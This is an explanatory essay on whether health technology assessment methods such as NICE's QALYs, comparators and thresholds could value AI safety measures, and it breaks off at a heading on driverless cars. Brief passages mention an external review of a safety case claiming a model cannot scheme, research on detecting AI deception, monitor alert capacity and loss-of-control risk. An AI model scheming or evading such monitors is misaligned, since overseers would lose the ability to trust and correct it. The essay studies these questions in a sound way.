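# Could health technology assessment methods be used to price AI safety measures?

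## How health technology assessment decides what a treatment is worth

An AI safety measure is anything people do to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, whether through technical safeguards, testing, delays, monitoring or safety research. These measures use money, computing power or time, all of which are limited. A company that spends a month testing a model cannot use that month to build a better filter for it, and a foundation that funds one research programme has less money for the next. Companies and funders therefore have to decide which measures are worth having and how much it is reasonable to give up for them.

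Health services face a similar choice whenever a new drug comes on the market. Many of them use health technology assessment (HTA), a structured appraisal of a treatment's benefits, costs and wider effects that helps the health system decide whether to adopt it. *Connecting minds and catalyzing collaboration* repeats the definition that the main associations in the field released in 2020, which says that HTA uses "explicit methods to determine the value of a health technology". Health technologies include medicines, devices, diagnostic tests, operations and ways of organising care.

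HTA is a candidate for AI safety because its practitioners also have to judge uncertain benefits under a limited budget. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out HTA for the National Health Service (NHS), whose budget is fixed, so the money for a new drug has to come out of other care. The evidence is usually incomplete, since clinical trials often end long before the patients die. NICE must still reach a decision, publish its reasons, and apply the same method to a cancer drug as to an asthma inhaler. The NHS must normally fund whatever NICE recommends within three months. NICE reports that it recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, probably in part because companies can lower their prices during the evaluation.

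### From the scope to the independent review

Technology appraisals follow the order of work in the NICE (2022) manual, last revised in March 2026. An appraisal starts with the scope, a document that defines the question to be answered. NICE's *The scope* lists the items to settle, including the patients, the technology and its place in the sequence of care, the outcomes that matter to patients, the costs to count and the time horizon.

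The scope also names the comparators, meaning what would happen without the technology. For NICE, that is established practice in the NHS, which may be a cheap generic drug or a medicine doctors prescribe outside its licence. A drug that works much better than no treatment may be only slightly better than the treatment patients already get. Medicines under managed access, a temporary and conditional form of adoption, do not qualify as comparators. NICE sends the draft scope to the company, patient groups, professional bodies and the makers of rival treatments, who normally have 28 days to comment.

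Under the timetable in NICE's *Developing the guidance*, the maker of a single new medicine then has 56 days from the invitation to submit its clinical evidence, normally with a working economic model whose code NICE can open and run. The company's medical director must sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the clinical trial data relevant to the scope, and the company must agree that drug regulators may pass such data straight to NICE. The party with the most to gain therefore writes the first version of the case, and NICE relies on disclosure and outside scrutiny to check it. For devices, diagnostics and digital products, companies instead answer requests for evidence, and outside reviewers carry out the assessment.

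NICE calls these reviewers the external assessment group. They check whether the submission addresses the scope, and NICE can send the company questions and requests for further analysis, which the company has 14 days to answer. The reviewers may then change the company's model and rerun it with assumptions they find more plausible. The company checks the facts in their report before it goes to the committee that decides.

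This review seems to matter a good deal in practice. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) reports that the committee's preferred estimate of value for money was closer to the reviewers' figure than to the company's in 55% of topics in 2023–2024 and 70% in 2024–2025. The ABPI is the trade body of the British drug industry and has an interest in showing that committees are strict, but if its count is right, a company cannot expect the committee to accept its figure.

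### The economic model and its unit

An economic model is a calculation, often in a spreadsheet, that simulates patients moving through different states of health under each treatment and adds up their outcomes and costs. Analysts need one to extend the results beyond the end of the trial, because a drug that prolongs life has effects for as long as the patient lives. NICE wants to see several versions of that extension, including one that assumes the benefit stops when the treatment does.

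NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year of life in full health, or its equivalent. Each state of health in the model has a utility, a number on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. The analyst multiplies the time a patient spends in each state by that state's utility and adds up the results.

The utilities combine patients' descriptions of their own health with the general public's valuations of different health states. Patients fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A conversion table turns their answers into a single number. NICE explains that this table is based on surveys in which members of the public judge how good or bad different states of health would be.

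Suppose a patient on current care would live four years at a utility of 0.6, for a total of 2.4 QALYs. On a new drug, the patient would live four years at 0.65 and another half-year at 0.6, for a total of 2.6 + 0.3 = 2.9 QALYs. The drug adds 0.5 QALY through better health and longer life. The figures would be slightly lower in an actual model, because NICE discounts both costs and health by 3.5% a year. At that rate, a QALY ten years from now counts as about 0.71 of a QALY today.

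Now suppose that the drug costs £15,000 more per patient than current care, after allowing for any savings on other treatment. The cost-effectiveness ratio compares the two differences:

cost-effectiveness ratio = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs = £15,000 ÷ 0.5 = £30,000 per QALY

Whether £30,000 is a good price for a QALY depends on the threshold, the highest cost per unit of benefit that the decision maker will normally accept. NICE works with a range, which went up in 2026 and now runs from £25,000 to £35,000. The idea behind a threshold is opportunity cost. If the NHS could produce one QALY elsewhere for £25,000, then each £25,000 that goes to a new drug costs some other patient a QALY. Net health benefit puts this loss into the sum directly:

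net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

| Threshold per QALY | QALYs gained per patient | QALYs the same £15,000 would produce elsewhere | Net health benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| £35,000 | 0.5 | about 0.43 | about +0.07 |

Treating 1,000 patients costs £15 million and gains them 500 QALYs. At the lower threshold, other patients lose 600 QALYs, so adopting the drug leaves the population 100 QALYs worse off overall. At the higher threshold, other patients lose about 429, and the population gains about 71 overall. The drug and the evidence for it are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about what the NHS would otherwise do with the money.

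NICE wants both figures, partly because the ratio sometimes misleads. Suppose a slightly worse drug saves £15,000 per patient and loses 0.5 QALY. Its ratio is also £30,000 per QALY, but here a higher ratio is better because it means a larger saving for each QALY lost. Net health benefit is easier to interpret because a positive number always means more health overall. At a £25,000 threshold, this drug's net health benefit is −0.5 plus 0.6, or +0.1 QALY. The same arithmetic would apply to a developer who wanted to replace a costly safeguard with a cheaper and weaker one.

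These calculations leave out some of a treatment's effects. NICE has a standard set of methods, the reference case, so that committees can compare appraisals. It includes all health effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers, but only the costs to the NHS and publicly funded social care. It excludes productivity, so if a drug gets people back to work, their output is not counted as a benefit. If a treatment for drug misuse would also cut crime, NICE can consider the benefit to other parts of government only by agreement with the Department of Health and Social Care, and then only in a separate analysis. A QALY normally counts the same whoever receives it, with some exceptions, such as for very severe conditions.

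### Committee, recommendation and price

An independent committee then meets to agree on a recommendation. The first part of the meeting is usually public. Committee members present the topic, clinical and patient experts help interpret the evidence, and the company and the outside reviewers answer questions. The committee then goes into private session, where it can discuss confidential data. Only the members and NICE's staff stay for the decision, and the staff take no part in it. According to NICE, committees normally decide by consensus.

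The committee uses judgement in applying the threshold. Below £25,000 per QALY, it will normally recommend the treatment, and if it refuses, it has to say what is implausible or uncertain in the model. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must refer explicitly to how certain the ratio is, to benefits that the QALY fails to capture, and to health inequalities. The drug in the example, at £30,000, falls in this range, so its ratio alone would not decide the recommendation. Above £35,000, the higher the ratio, the stronger the case for the treatment has to be. NICE also expects committees to want more certainty when a treatment would take a larger share of NHS resources, because a mistake would then cost more.

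The committee can recommend a treatment for all the patients its licence covers or only for some of them, such as those with a particular form of the disease. It can also recommend a medicine for managed access, hold back funding until there is more research, or say that the NHS should not use the treatment. When the committee leans towards refusal, or towards a narrower use than the company and the experts proposed, NICE normally publishes a draft and gives interested parties 28 days to respond before the committee meets again. Organisations with formal standing in the appraisal can still appeal against the final draft.

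The committee cannot set the price. But the price is part of the extra cost, so every judgement about value implies a price at which the judgement would change. The drug in the example gains 0.5 QALY, so at £25,000 per QALY it can justify an extra cost of £12,500. If the company cut the price by £2,500 per patient, the drug would reach the bottom of the range, making the committee's decision much easier.

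Companies negotiate the price during the appraisal rather than after it. A company that wants its treatment appraised at less than the list price normally offers the NHS a discount with its first submission. The discount is usually confidential, and NHS England has to approve it. If the committee does not recommend the treatment at its first meeting and its assumptions are clear, the company has seven days to accept those assumptions and one chance at that stage to increase the discount. In harder cases, NHS England may negotiate a more complex agreement.

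Affordability is separate from value for money. If a medicine is likely to add more than £40 million a year to NHS spending in any of its first three years, NHS England offers to discuss the price with the company, even if the medicine's cost-effectiveness ratio is good. NHS England may also ask for more time before it has to pay for the medicine.

In a large share of appraisals, NICE cannot publish the exact ratio behind the decision, because readers could use it to work out the confidential discount. It then states only whether the ratio was above or below the level that might represent value for money, so outsiders can follow the committee's reasoning but cannot repeat the calculation.

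### Systems that rate added benefit

Some countries base HTA on cost per QALY, but several large ones use other methods. *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* contrasts England's model, which is built around cost-effectiveness, with Germany's, which is built around added clinical benefit.

In Germany, a company can at first sell a new drug at its own price. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) chooses a comparator, and the company must submit a dossier to prove that the drug has an additional benefit over it, as the G-BA's *The benefit assessment of medicinal products* describes. The G-BA, or a research institute on its behalf, assesses the claim within three months of the drug's authorisation. Hearings follow, and after another three months the G-BA passes a resolution on the extent of the added benefit and which patients get it. If the G-BA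 finds an added benefit, the association of health insurance funds and the company negotiate a price, and an arbitration board sets one if they can't agree. Otherwise, a year of treatment may not cost more than it would with the comparator.

The two countries also treat evidence differently. According to *Evidence quality and uncertainties considered in appraisal documents of drugs*, NICE typically reviews all the clinical studies a company submits, while the G-BA may leave a study out of its rating. The G-BA does not usually accept a comparison between separate trials that doesn't adjust for differences between their patients.

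France assesses cost-effectiveness in only a minority of cases. Its HTA body, the Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS), separately rates each medicine's clinical benefit, which guides the decision to reimburse it, and its improvement over existing treatments, which feeds into talks about the price. According to *Around The World in HTAs*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, a company must add a cost-effectiveness analysis when it claims at least a moderate improvement and meets a further condition, such as expected sales of €20 million a year. There is no formal cost-effectiveness threshold. In 2024 HAS issued 360 drug appraisals and only 19 appraisals of the efficiency of drugs.

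Since January 2025, the European Union has been moving part of the clinical assessment to a shared level, starting with cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene therapy. Member states must take the joint reports into account, but each still decides for itself what the added benefit is worth. This separation is useful for thinking about AI, because experts can often judge whether a new safeguard adds anything to existing ones without an equivalent of the QALY, much as the G-BA judges a drug against its comparator. But a health minister cannot tell from a "considerable" benefit in one disease and a "minor" one in another where the next million euros would do more good. Ratings of two safety measures aimed at different harms would have the same limitation.

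### Three AI decisions that a price could serve

Pricing an AI safety measure, in the sense HTA suggests, means working out how much cost its benefit would justify, whether or not anyone buys or sells it. At least three kinds of decision maker could use such a figure, and HTA suits some of their situations better than others.

A company that runs a chatbot might consider adding a second AI model to screen every answer for help with making weapons. The screening would use computing power on each reply, slow the service and block some harmless requests from chemistry students. Like the NHS, the company has a budget, so it would want to know whether the harm prevented justifies these drawbacks, and whether a simpler filter would do nearly as well at a tenth of the cost. But most of the people a weapon would hurt are not its customers, so an appraisal from the company's own point of view could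 reject a safeguard that is well worth having for society. NICE uses its reference case to settle whose costs and benefits count before it considers any particular drug.

A regulator may have to appraise an AI system and decide whether it should be released, released with conditions or held back. The system might be a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The regulator could let anyone use it, restrict it for six months to vetted companies that would repair their own programs first, or refuse to allow its release. Most of the loss from restricting or refusing release would not appear in any public budget, because it would be work that people could have done with the model in the meantime, including finding and fixing flaws at smaller firms.

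A drug regulator, rather than the HTA body, usually decides whether a company may sell a medicine. NICE does not publish its final guidance until the medicine has UK approval. If NICE then refuses the medicine, the NHS does not routinely pay for it, but the company can still sell it. An AI regulator that borrowed from HTA would be using a method for spending decisions to help with a licensing decision. Weighing benefits against harms would still make sense, but a threshold that reflects what a fixed budget could buy elsewhere would need some other justification.

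A funder choosing between programmes is the closest match to NICE's position, because the budget is fixed and money for one proposal comes out of the other. A foundation with £10 million for the coming year might have two proposals that would each take the whole sum, one for research into detecting when AI models deceive their users and one to train and pay independent testers. The foundation could write down the extra cost of each proposal in an afternoon. To complete the ratio, it would need to express better detection of deception and better outside testing in the same unit, and estimate how much of it each proposal would produce.

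## Defining the measure, the comparator and the unit of benefit

Before estimating anything, the foundation choosing between research on deception and independent testers needs to specify exactly what it would be paying for, what would happen if it kept the money, and what to count as a benefit. NICE settles the same points in the scope. Much of this is easy for a drug, because the drug has a name, a dose and a licence, doctors already treat the disease in some way, and NICE counts QALYs. An AI safety measure usually has no such specification, no established practice to compare it with and no agreed unit of benefit.

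### What counts as a measure

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 safety measures from 13 widely discussed documents dating from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a Californian bill. They sorted 815 of the measures into four categories and 23 subcategories; the other 16 did not fit any of them.

The largest category, with 295 entries, covers operations such as testing, monitoring and responding to incidents. Governance has 248 entries and transparency 171. Technical safeguards, which many people would think of first, have 101. The list includes removing hazardous knowledge from a model, checking customers' identities, giving whistleblowers anonymous channels, limiting the size of an investor's stake, and measuring a company's carbon footprint. The 16 leftover entries include "avoiding hype", testimony to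 policymakers and a safety-first culture.

These counts show what the documents mention, which may have little to do with what works. The authors did not assess effectiveness or cost, or how the measures interact. They also found that many entries do not specify which risk they address, whereas NICE would have to name the disease to write a scope for a drug. Seven of the 13 documents link their measures to risks explicitly, two do so by implication, and four do not link them at all.

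The names of the measures don't help much either. "Red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, covers many methods and many kinds of threat, and there is little agreement on who should do it. Appraising red teaming in general would be like appraising surgery in general. A definition specific enough to appraise might say that ten outside biologists spend four weeks trying to get one named model to help them make a pathogen, and that the company does not release the model until it has fixed what they find.

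The condition about fixing is essential because testing prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. HTA bodies have the same problem with diagnostic tests, so analysts link a test's accuracy to the treatment that follows, and the treatment to patients' outcomes. Many of the governance and transparency measures would need a similar chain, often with more links and less evidence for each. A safety-first culture may matter more than any filter, but nobody can buy a defined amount of it, so it is hard to see how HTA could appraise it.

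### Products that change after the decision

Even a well-defined measure may not stay the same for long, a problem NICE has met in medical AI. According to the NICE Decision Support Unit's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)*, the AI products that NICE assesses have typically been fixed algorithms, such as those that help process images, but NICE will probably soon have to produce guidance on general-purpose models. The unit, a group of academics that NICE funds, therefore examined whether the existing methods would work for such models. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues report its findings in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (February 2026), which is not binding on NICE.

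Hill and colleagues define frontier AI by its behaviour rather than its size, as AI that changes in meaningful ways after deployment and whose effects depend heavily on how people set it up. Their main example is a "copilot" that drafts notes and finds information inside a patient-record system. The supplier may replace the underlying model. The supplier or the hospital may also change the documents the copilot searches, the instructions that shape its answers, its safety limits, or the rule that a doctor must approve what it writes. Any of these changes could affect patients and costs, and they sometimes come without a new version number.

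Evidence on drugs also ages as new rivals appear and medical practice changes, but the drug remains the same molecule. An AI product may itself change, so the system a committee assessed may not be the one a hospital is using a year later. Hill and colleagues call this loss of relevance "evidence decay".

Their remedies start with a detailed specification of the system, including its models, instructions, data sources, filters, intended users and human supervision. NICE would tie its recommendation to that version, configuration and use. It would list in advance the changes that should trigger a review, such as a new group of patients, more autonomy or a change to the safety limits. Signs of trouble in everyday use would also trigger one. For example, a tool that flags urgent patients for a clinician would need a review if the hospital let it book appointments itself.

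Between reviews, the developer would follow a change-control plan like those the US Food and Drug Administration uses. The plan sets out the updates the developer expects to make, how it will test them and the standards the product must still meet. NICE would also judge the human and the AI together, so if a tool saves a doctor ten minutes of typing but adds eight minutes of checking, NICE would count the benefit as two minutes.

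Hill and colleagues rank these ideas by how easily NICE could adopt them. This is their own judgement, and it covers 12 recommendations in all:

| Feasibility | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| High, near term | Judge the human and AI together; justify the comparator explicitly; disclose limits and intended use; include running costs and uncertainty over the product's life |
| Moderate, needs piloting | Tie guidance to a version and configuration, with review triggers; plan evidence from real use; recommend conditionally; add a short checklist |
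| Lower, longer term | Require a structured specification; require change-control plans; count the work of buying, connecting and securing the system; build up NICE's own expertise |

An idea in the middle row of the ranking depends on one in the bottom row, because NICE cannot tie its guidance to a version that nobody has specified. If review triggers are too strict, developers may update quietly to avoid them, and if they are too loose, important changes go through without scrutiny. Hill and colleagues add that NICE used to promise reviews of its ordinary guidance after a set period but carried out relatively few of them.

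Most of this carries over to technical safeguards, but the specification for a filter has to describe the model it guards as well as the filter itself. Suppose a filter catches 95% of one model's dangerous answers. If the next model can use software tools to carry out tasks, it may do harm without writing anything the same filter would recognise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a suitable trigger: developers should re-test the affected parts after any material change to a model's training data, architecture, tools or mode of release, rather than rely on earlier assessments.

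A company that appraises its own safeguards has an advantage over NICE because its own engineers make the updates, so change-control plans may be easier for an AI developer than for a health service. Outside reviewers lack this advantage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to check Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while hiding them. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or also the software that lets it act and the rest of the deployment. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that this weakness is general, because there is no standard way to list the components an AI system depends on.

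Assessing staff and software together also makes sense for monitoring. If a detector raises 1,000 alerts a day and the staff can read only 100, a more sensitive detector may add very little benefit.

Review triggers are much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, a step that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls irreversible. A regulator could discover that its assessment was out of date, but it could not recall the downloaded copies. Nearly all the value of appraising an open-weight model therefore has to come before release. Research programmes need another kind of definition because their product doesn't exist yet. A funder could specify the question, the team and the number of years, but not a version.

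### What would happen otherwise

Comparators are already a weak point in studies of medical AI. Hill and colleagues found that these studies often compare one algorithm with another rather than with the care patients get. They also note that some clinicians use general chatbots without their employer's approval. If a hospital rejects an official tool, its staff may use chatbots unofficially rather than use no AI.

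The same thing can happen with safety measures, and it can change the result enormously. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a company's chatbot to help them with a cyberattack. Without any AI, 5% of them would succeed, and with the chatbot's full help, 20% would. The company is considering a new filter that would stop 90% of them from getting help. It already has an older filter, which stops 70%. The people it stops may give up on AI, or they may download an open-weight model that gives them an 18% chance of success. All these figures are invented, but the arithmetic is simple:

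| What blocked users do | Comparator | Attacks a year under the comparator | Attacks a year with the new filter | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up on AI | No filter | 200 | 65 | 135 |
| Give up on AI | Older filter | 95 | 65 | 30 |
| Use an open-weight model | No filter | 200 | 182 | 18 |
| Use an open-weight model | Older filter | 186 | 182 | 4 |

In the first row, 900 people are left with a 5% chance and 100 with a 20% chance, which gives 45 + 20 = 65 attacks. In the third row, the 900 have an 18% chance, which gives 162 + 20 = 182. The filter works equally well in every row, but it prevents 135 attacks in one and 4 in another, depending on what the company already has and where the attackers can go.

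NICE's standard of established practice implies that the company should normally use its older filter as the comparator, and should count the open-weight model if attackers would switch to it. Whether people would switch depends on the harm. Someone planning an attack has a reason to look for another model, but a distressed teenager who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot probably wasn't comparing chatbots, so a filter against that advice may keep most of its benefit whatever other companies do.

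For a decision about releasing a model, the corresponding idea is marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. In the same example, suppose that attackers would carry out 50 successful attacks a year without AI, 150 with the company's previous model, 180 with the best open-weight model and 200 with the new model if it had no safeguards. Releasing the new model without safeguards would then add 150 attacks a year relative to no AI, 50 relative to the previous model and 20 relative to the open-weight model.

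OpenAI made a comparison of this kind with real models before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, testing practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. The release therefore seems to have added little to what people could already download, though it may have added a good deal compared with a world without such models, since the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Nobody knows how many attacks a point on these tests corresponds to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it remains unclear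 how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

There is a good case for using competitors' models as the baseline. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a costly safeguard may add almost no safety, and the appraisal should report that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes this view of open-weight models that only duplicate capabilities already cheap and easy to get. But it also notes that few evaluations make this comparison systematically, and that users can modify a model after release in ways that weaken its protections.

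By October 2025, at least six companies had referred to competitors' models in their safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge when a rival's model justifies lowering their own safeguards. A company would have to show that the rival model is as capable as its own, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies already find it hard to measure the capabilities of their own models, and they may not know about all of a rival's safeguards. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so two unsafe chatbots do more damage than one.

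The larger problem is that small increases in risk can add up when everyone uses this baseline. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 25 attacks a year compared with the best model already available. The unprotected model in the example, which adds 20, would pass. If six releases in a row each added 25, they would take the annual total from 50 to 200 without anyone breaking the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns of it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice of comparing each open-weight release with the last one a slippery slope.

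European transport regulation has a stricter version of the idea. Williams and colleagues cite the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which would prevent a railway from making each new system slightly more dangerous than the last. The AI policies are looser because they allow increases in danger that a company considers small.

Competitors also influence one another's baselines, so the comparison is easier to distort than it is for NICE. A drug company can't normally make its product look better by making other treatments worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the possibility that each AI company will behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. There are signs of movement in this direction. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind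 and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach danger limits, in some cases citing conditions that depend on competitors.

Appraisers could deal with much of this by reporting two comparisons. A comparison with current practice would show what this decision changes, and one with a fixed past date would show how far the total risk has risen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also distinguishes between fixed historical standards and marginal risk. In the example, the regulator would see both the 20 attacks that the new model adds and the 150 that have accumulated since before AI. It could then respond to the second figure with a rule for every developer. If that rule also covered open-weight models, its benefit would be closer to the 135 in the table than to the 18.

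The increases should be in absolute numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For some risks, a baseline without AI is not very informative. If the risk is that people lose control of an AI system, all of it is additional to that baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts most of its scenarios by using historical records to estimate the risk without language models, but it has no such starting point for loss-of-control scenarios.

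### What to count

A company choosing between two filters against cyberattacks can compare them by the number of attacks or the losses those attacks cause. It needs a common unit only when it has to compare different harms, for example if the same money could instead pay for a filter against dangerous medical advice. Funders and regulators routinely have to make such comparisons.

Deaths averted are the most obvious common unit, and QALYs improve on them by including illness and years of life lost. They would suit an appraisal of safeguards against bad medical advice or help with making a pathogen, and would let a foundation compare AI safety with vaccines or malaria nets. But the questionnaire behind the QALY covers only health and everyday activities. A healthy person could give the same answers as the year before even if their country had just lost free elections, or their government had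 handed its main decisions to AI systems that no human could overrule. QALYs would reflect these losses only if they later made people ill, anxious or unable to carry on with their lives.

Benefit measured in percentage points of catastrophe probability can include such losses if the definition of a catastrophe does. If a measure lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, its benefit is 0.1 percentage points. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides estimates that could be used in this kind of calculation. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated how likely 24 risks were to cause different levels of harm within five years. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy.

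The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With pragmatic safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. This comparison is the right form for an appraisal because it covers the same risks with and without action. But the scenario groups the safety measures together, so the figures don't show how much any one measure contributes. The figures are also averages of personal judgement, and the authors warn that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across the 10% threshold.

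The unit also does not reflect the size of the catastrophe. Cutting the chance of an event by 0.1 percentage points prevents 1,000 expected deaths if the event would kill a million people, and a million expected deaths if it would kill a billion. A disaster that kills 900,000 people and stays below the other limits is not counted at all. Percentage points also cannot safely be added across risks, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. This is still probably the most direct unit available for a funder concerned mainly with extreme events, but it would be nearly useless to a bank choosing a safeguard against fraud.

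Money is a practical unit of benefit because the cost of a safeguard is already measured in it. A regulator could subtract that cost, along with the value of the work people could not do because of the safeguard, from the damage the safeguard prevents. Money works well for fraud, theft and broken equipment. To include deaths, the regulator has to put a price on them, and US agencies routinely use $10 million or more per life, according to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*.

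Laws and risk scales often put deaths and money side by side without stating a price. New York's RAISE Act treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, who had no definition of severe harm from the company, chose more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion. Dividing the money by the number of people gives the price at which the two limits would be equally bad:

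| Definition | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Reviewers of the safety case | 100 killed | $1 billion | $10 million |
| "Catastrophic" in the expert survey | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

These definitions were meant to set thresholds rather than prices, so the last column is not a criticism of them, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the categories in an appraisal. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold in the same row. A safeguard for the financial system could therefore reach the top category far more easily than one that saves lives.

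Political freedom and other rights are harder still to price. The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, including harm to rights such as free expression and a fair trial. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) discuss the objection that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction in terms. They think numbers can still have a place, provided that severity comes first and the law weighs harms against the system's purpose. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace but allows it for medical or safety reasons, a trade-off lawmakers made without pricing privacy or dignity. Gasiola and colleagues also expect "risk hacking" if companies are allowed to choose how to calculate risk, because a lower score means fewer obligations.

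Severity scales avoid prices by placing different harms on the same level. In the expert survey, the top level included the worldwide collapse of democracy and permanent authoritarian rule alongside mass death. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has a six-level scale whose highest level includes AI capturing nearly all economic value. Such scales are the easiest way to include losses of freedom and control in an appraisal. Their weakness is that somebody has to decide which harms belong on the same level. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their scale also left out harm to animals and to AI systems.

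The steps between severity levels are also unequal. On the six-level scale, the minimum number of deaths rises from 1 at level 1 to 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and, at level 6, 500 million. At those minimums, lowering a risk by one level saves about 19 lives if it starts at level 2 and almost 500 million if it starts at level 6. Average severity scores can also mislead. In the expert survey, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. A regulator could reasonably use a severity scale to decide which systems need a full appraisal, but dividing the cost of a safeguard by the number of levels by which it lowers the risk would produce a ratio with no clear meaning.

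No single unit suits all three kinds of decision maker. A company can usually use attacks, deaths or money, as long as it includes harm to people outside the company. A regulator will probably need to use money or deaths for the harms it can measure, and write a separate judgement on rights and human control. NICE's committees already do something similar when they consider benefits that the QALY doesn't capture.

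The foundation with £10 million has the hardest comparison. It could measure the deception research in quality-adjusted research years, which count research work weighted by its quality, but that unit would not help it value the independent testers. It could measure both proposals in percentage points of catastrophe probability, but the experts' average estimate for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, and either proposal would probably change the true figure by a tiny fraction of that range.

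## Evidence that a safety measure reduces harm

After choosing a unit of benefit, the foundation must estimate how many units each proposal would produce. For a drug, that estimate starts with a clinical trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the new treatment or the comparator and record each group's outcomes. Hardly anyone has tested an AI safety measure in a trial that counts harm. Most of the evidence comes from tests whose connection with harm is uncertain, a problem that HTA bodies also face in a milder form.

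### From trial results to lifetime benefit

To estimate a drug's lifetime benefit from a two-year trial, analysts fit a curve to the deaths in each group and extend it beyond the trial. Suppose that 20% of surviving patients die each year on current care and 15% on the new drug, with deaths counted at the end of each year. During the trial, the new drug adds an average of 0.05 years of life per patient. If the death rates never change, average survival rises from 5 years to about 6.7, a gain of 1.7 years. If the drug's advantage ends with the trial, the total gain is less than half a year. In both cases, about 90% or more of the estimated gain comes after the trial, when no patients were observed.

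Many trials are too short or too small to count deaths or strokes. Researchers then use a surrogate outcome, something easy to measure that stands in for the harm or benefit that matters. For example, blood pressure stands in for strokes, and tumour growth for death from cancer. The analyst needs separate evidence to convert the surrogate into QALYs.

In its manual, NICE ranks the evidence that a surrogate outcome predicts the final outcome. The weakest kind is a plausible biological reason for the connection, and the next is a consistent association in observational studies. The strongest comes from randomised trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the final outcome by a corresponding amount. NICE wants the economic model to include the uncertainty in converting one outcome to the other. It also wants companies to justify using a relationship found for drugs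 that work in a different way. It sometimes has to accept weaker evidence, as when it relied on laboratory tests to judge new antibiotics.

A plausible reason to expect a measure to reduce harm can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths.

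### Four stages between a test and harm

The effect of an AI safeguard usually passes through four stages: the score on a test, the AI's behaviour in everyday use, the number of incidents, and the harm those incidents do. Some of the effect can disappear at each stage. In the earlier example, a filter that stopped 90% of would-be attackers from getting help prevented only 9% of attacks if the people it blocked switched to an open-weight model.

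Developers and outside testers measure the first stage for most major models. Evidence on everyday behaviour is much less complete because the companies hold most of the records. Several groups collect incident reports, but they usually don't know how many uses of AI the incidents came from. Research programmes have an extra initial stage because nobody knows how much safety a given amount of research produces.

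Driverless cars are the main case in which anyone has measured the last stage well. They share roads with human drivers, whose crashes injure people every day, and both companies and the police record crashes.

### Driverless cars

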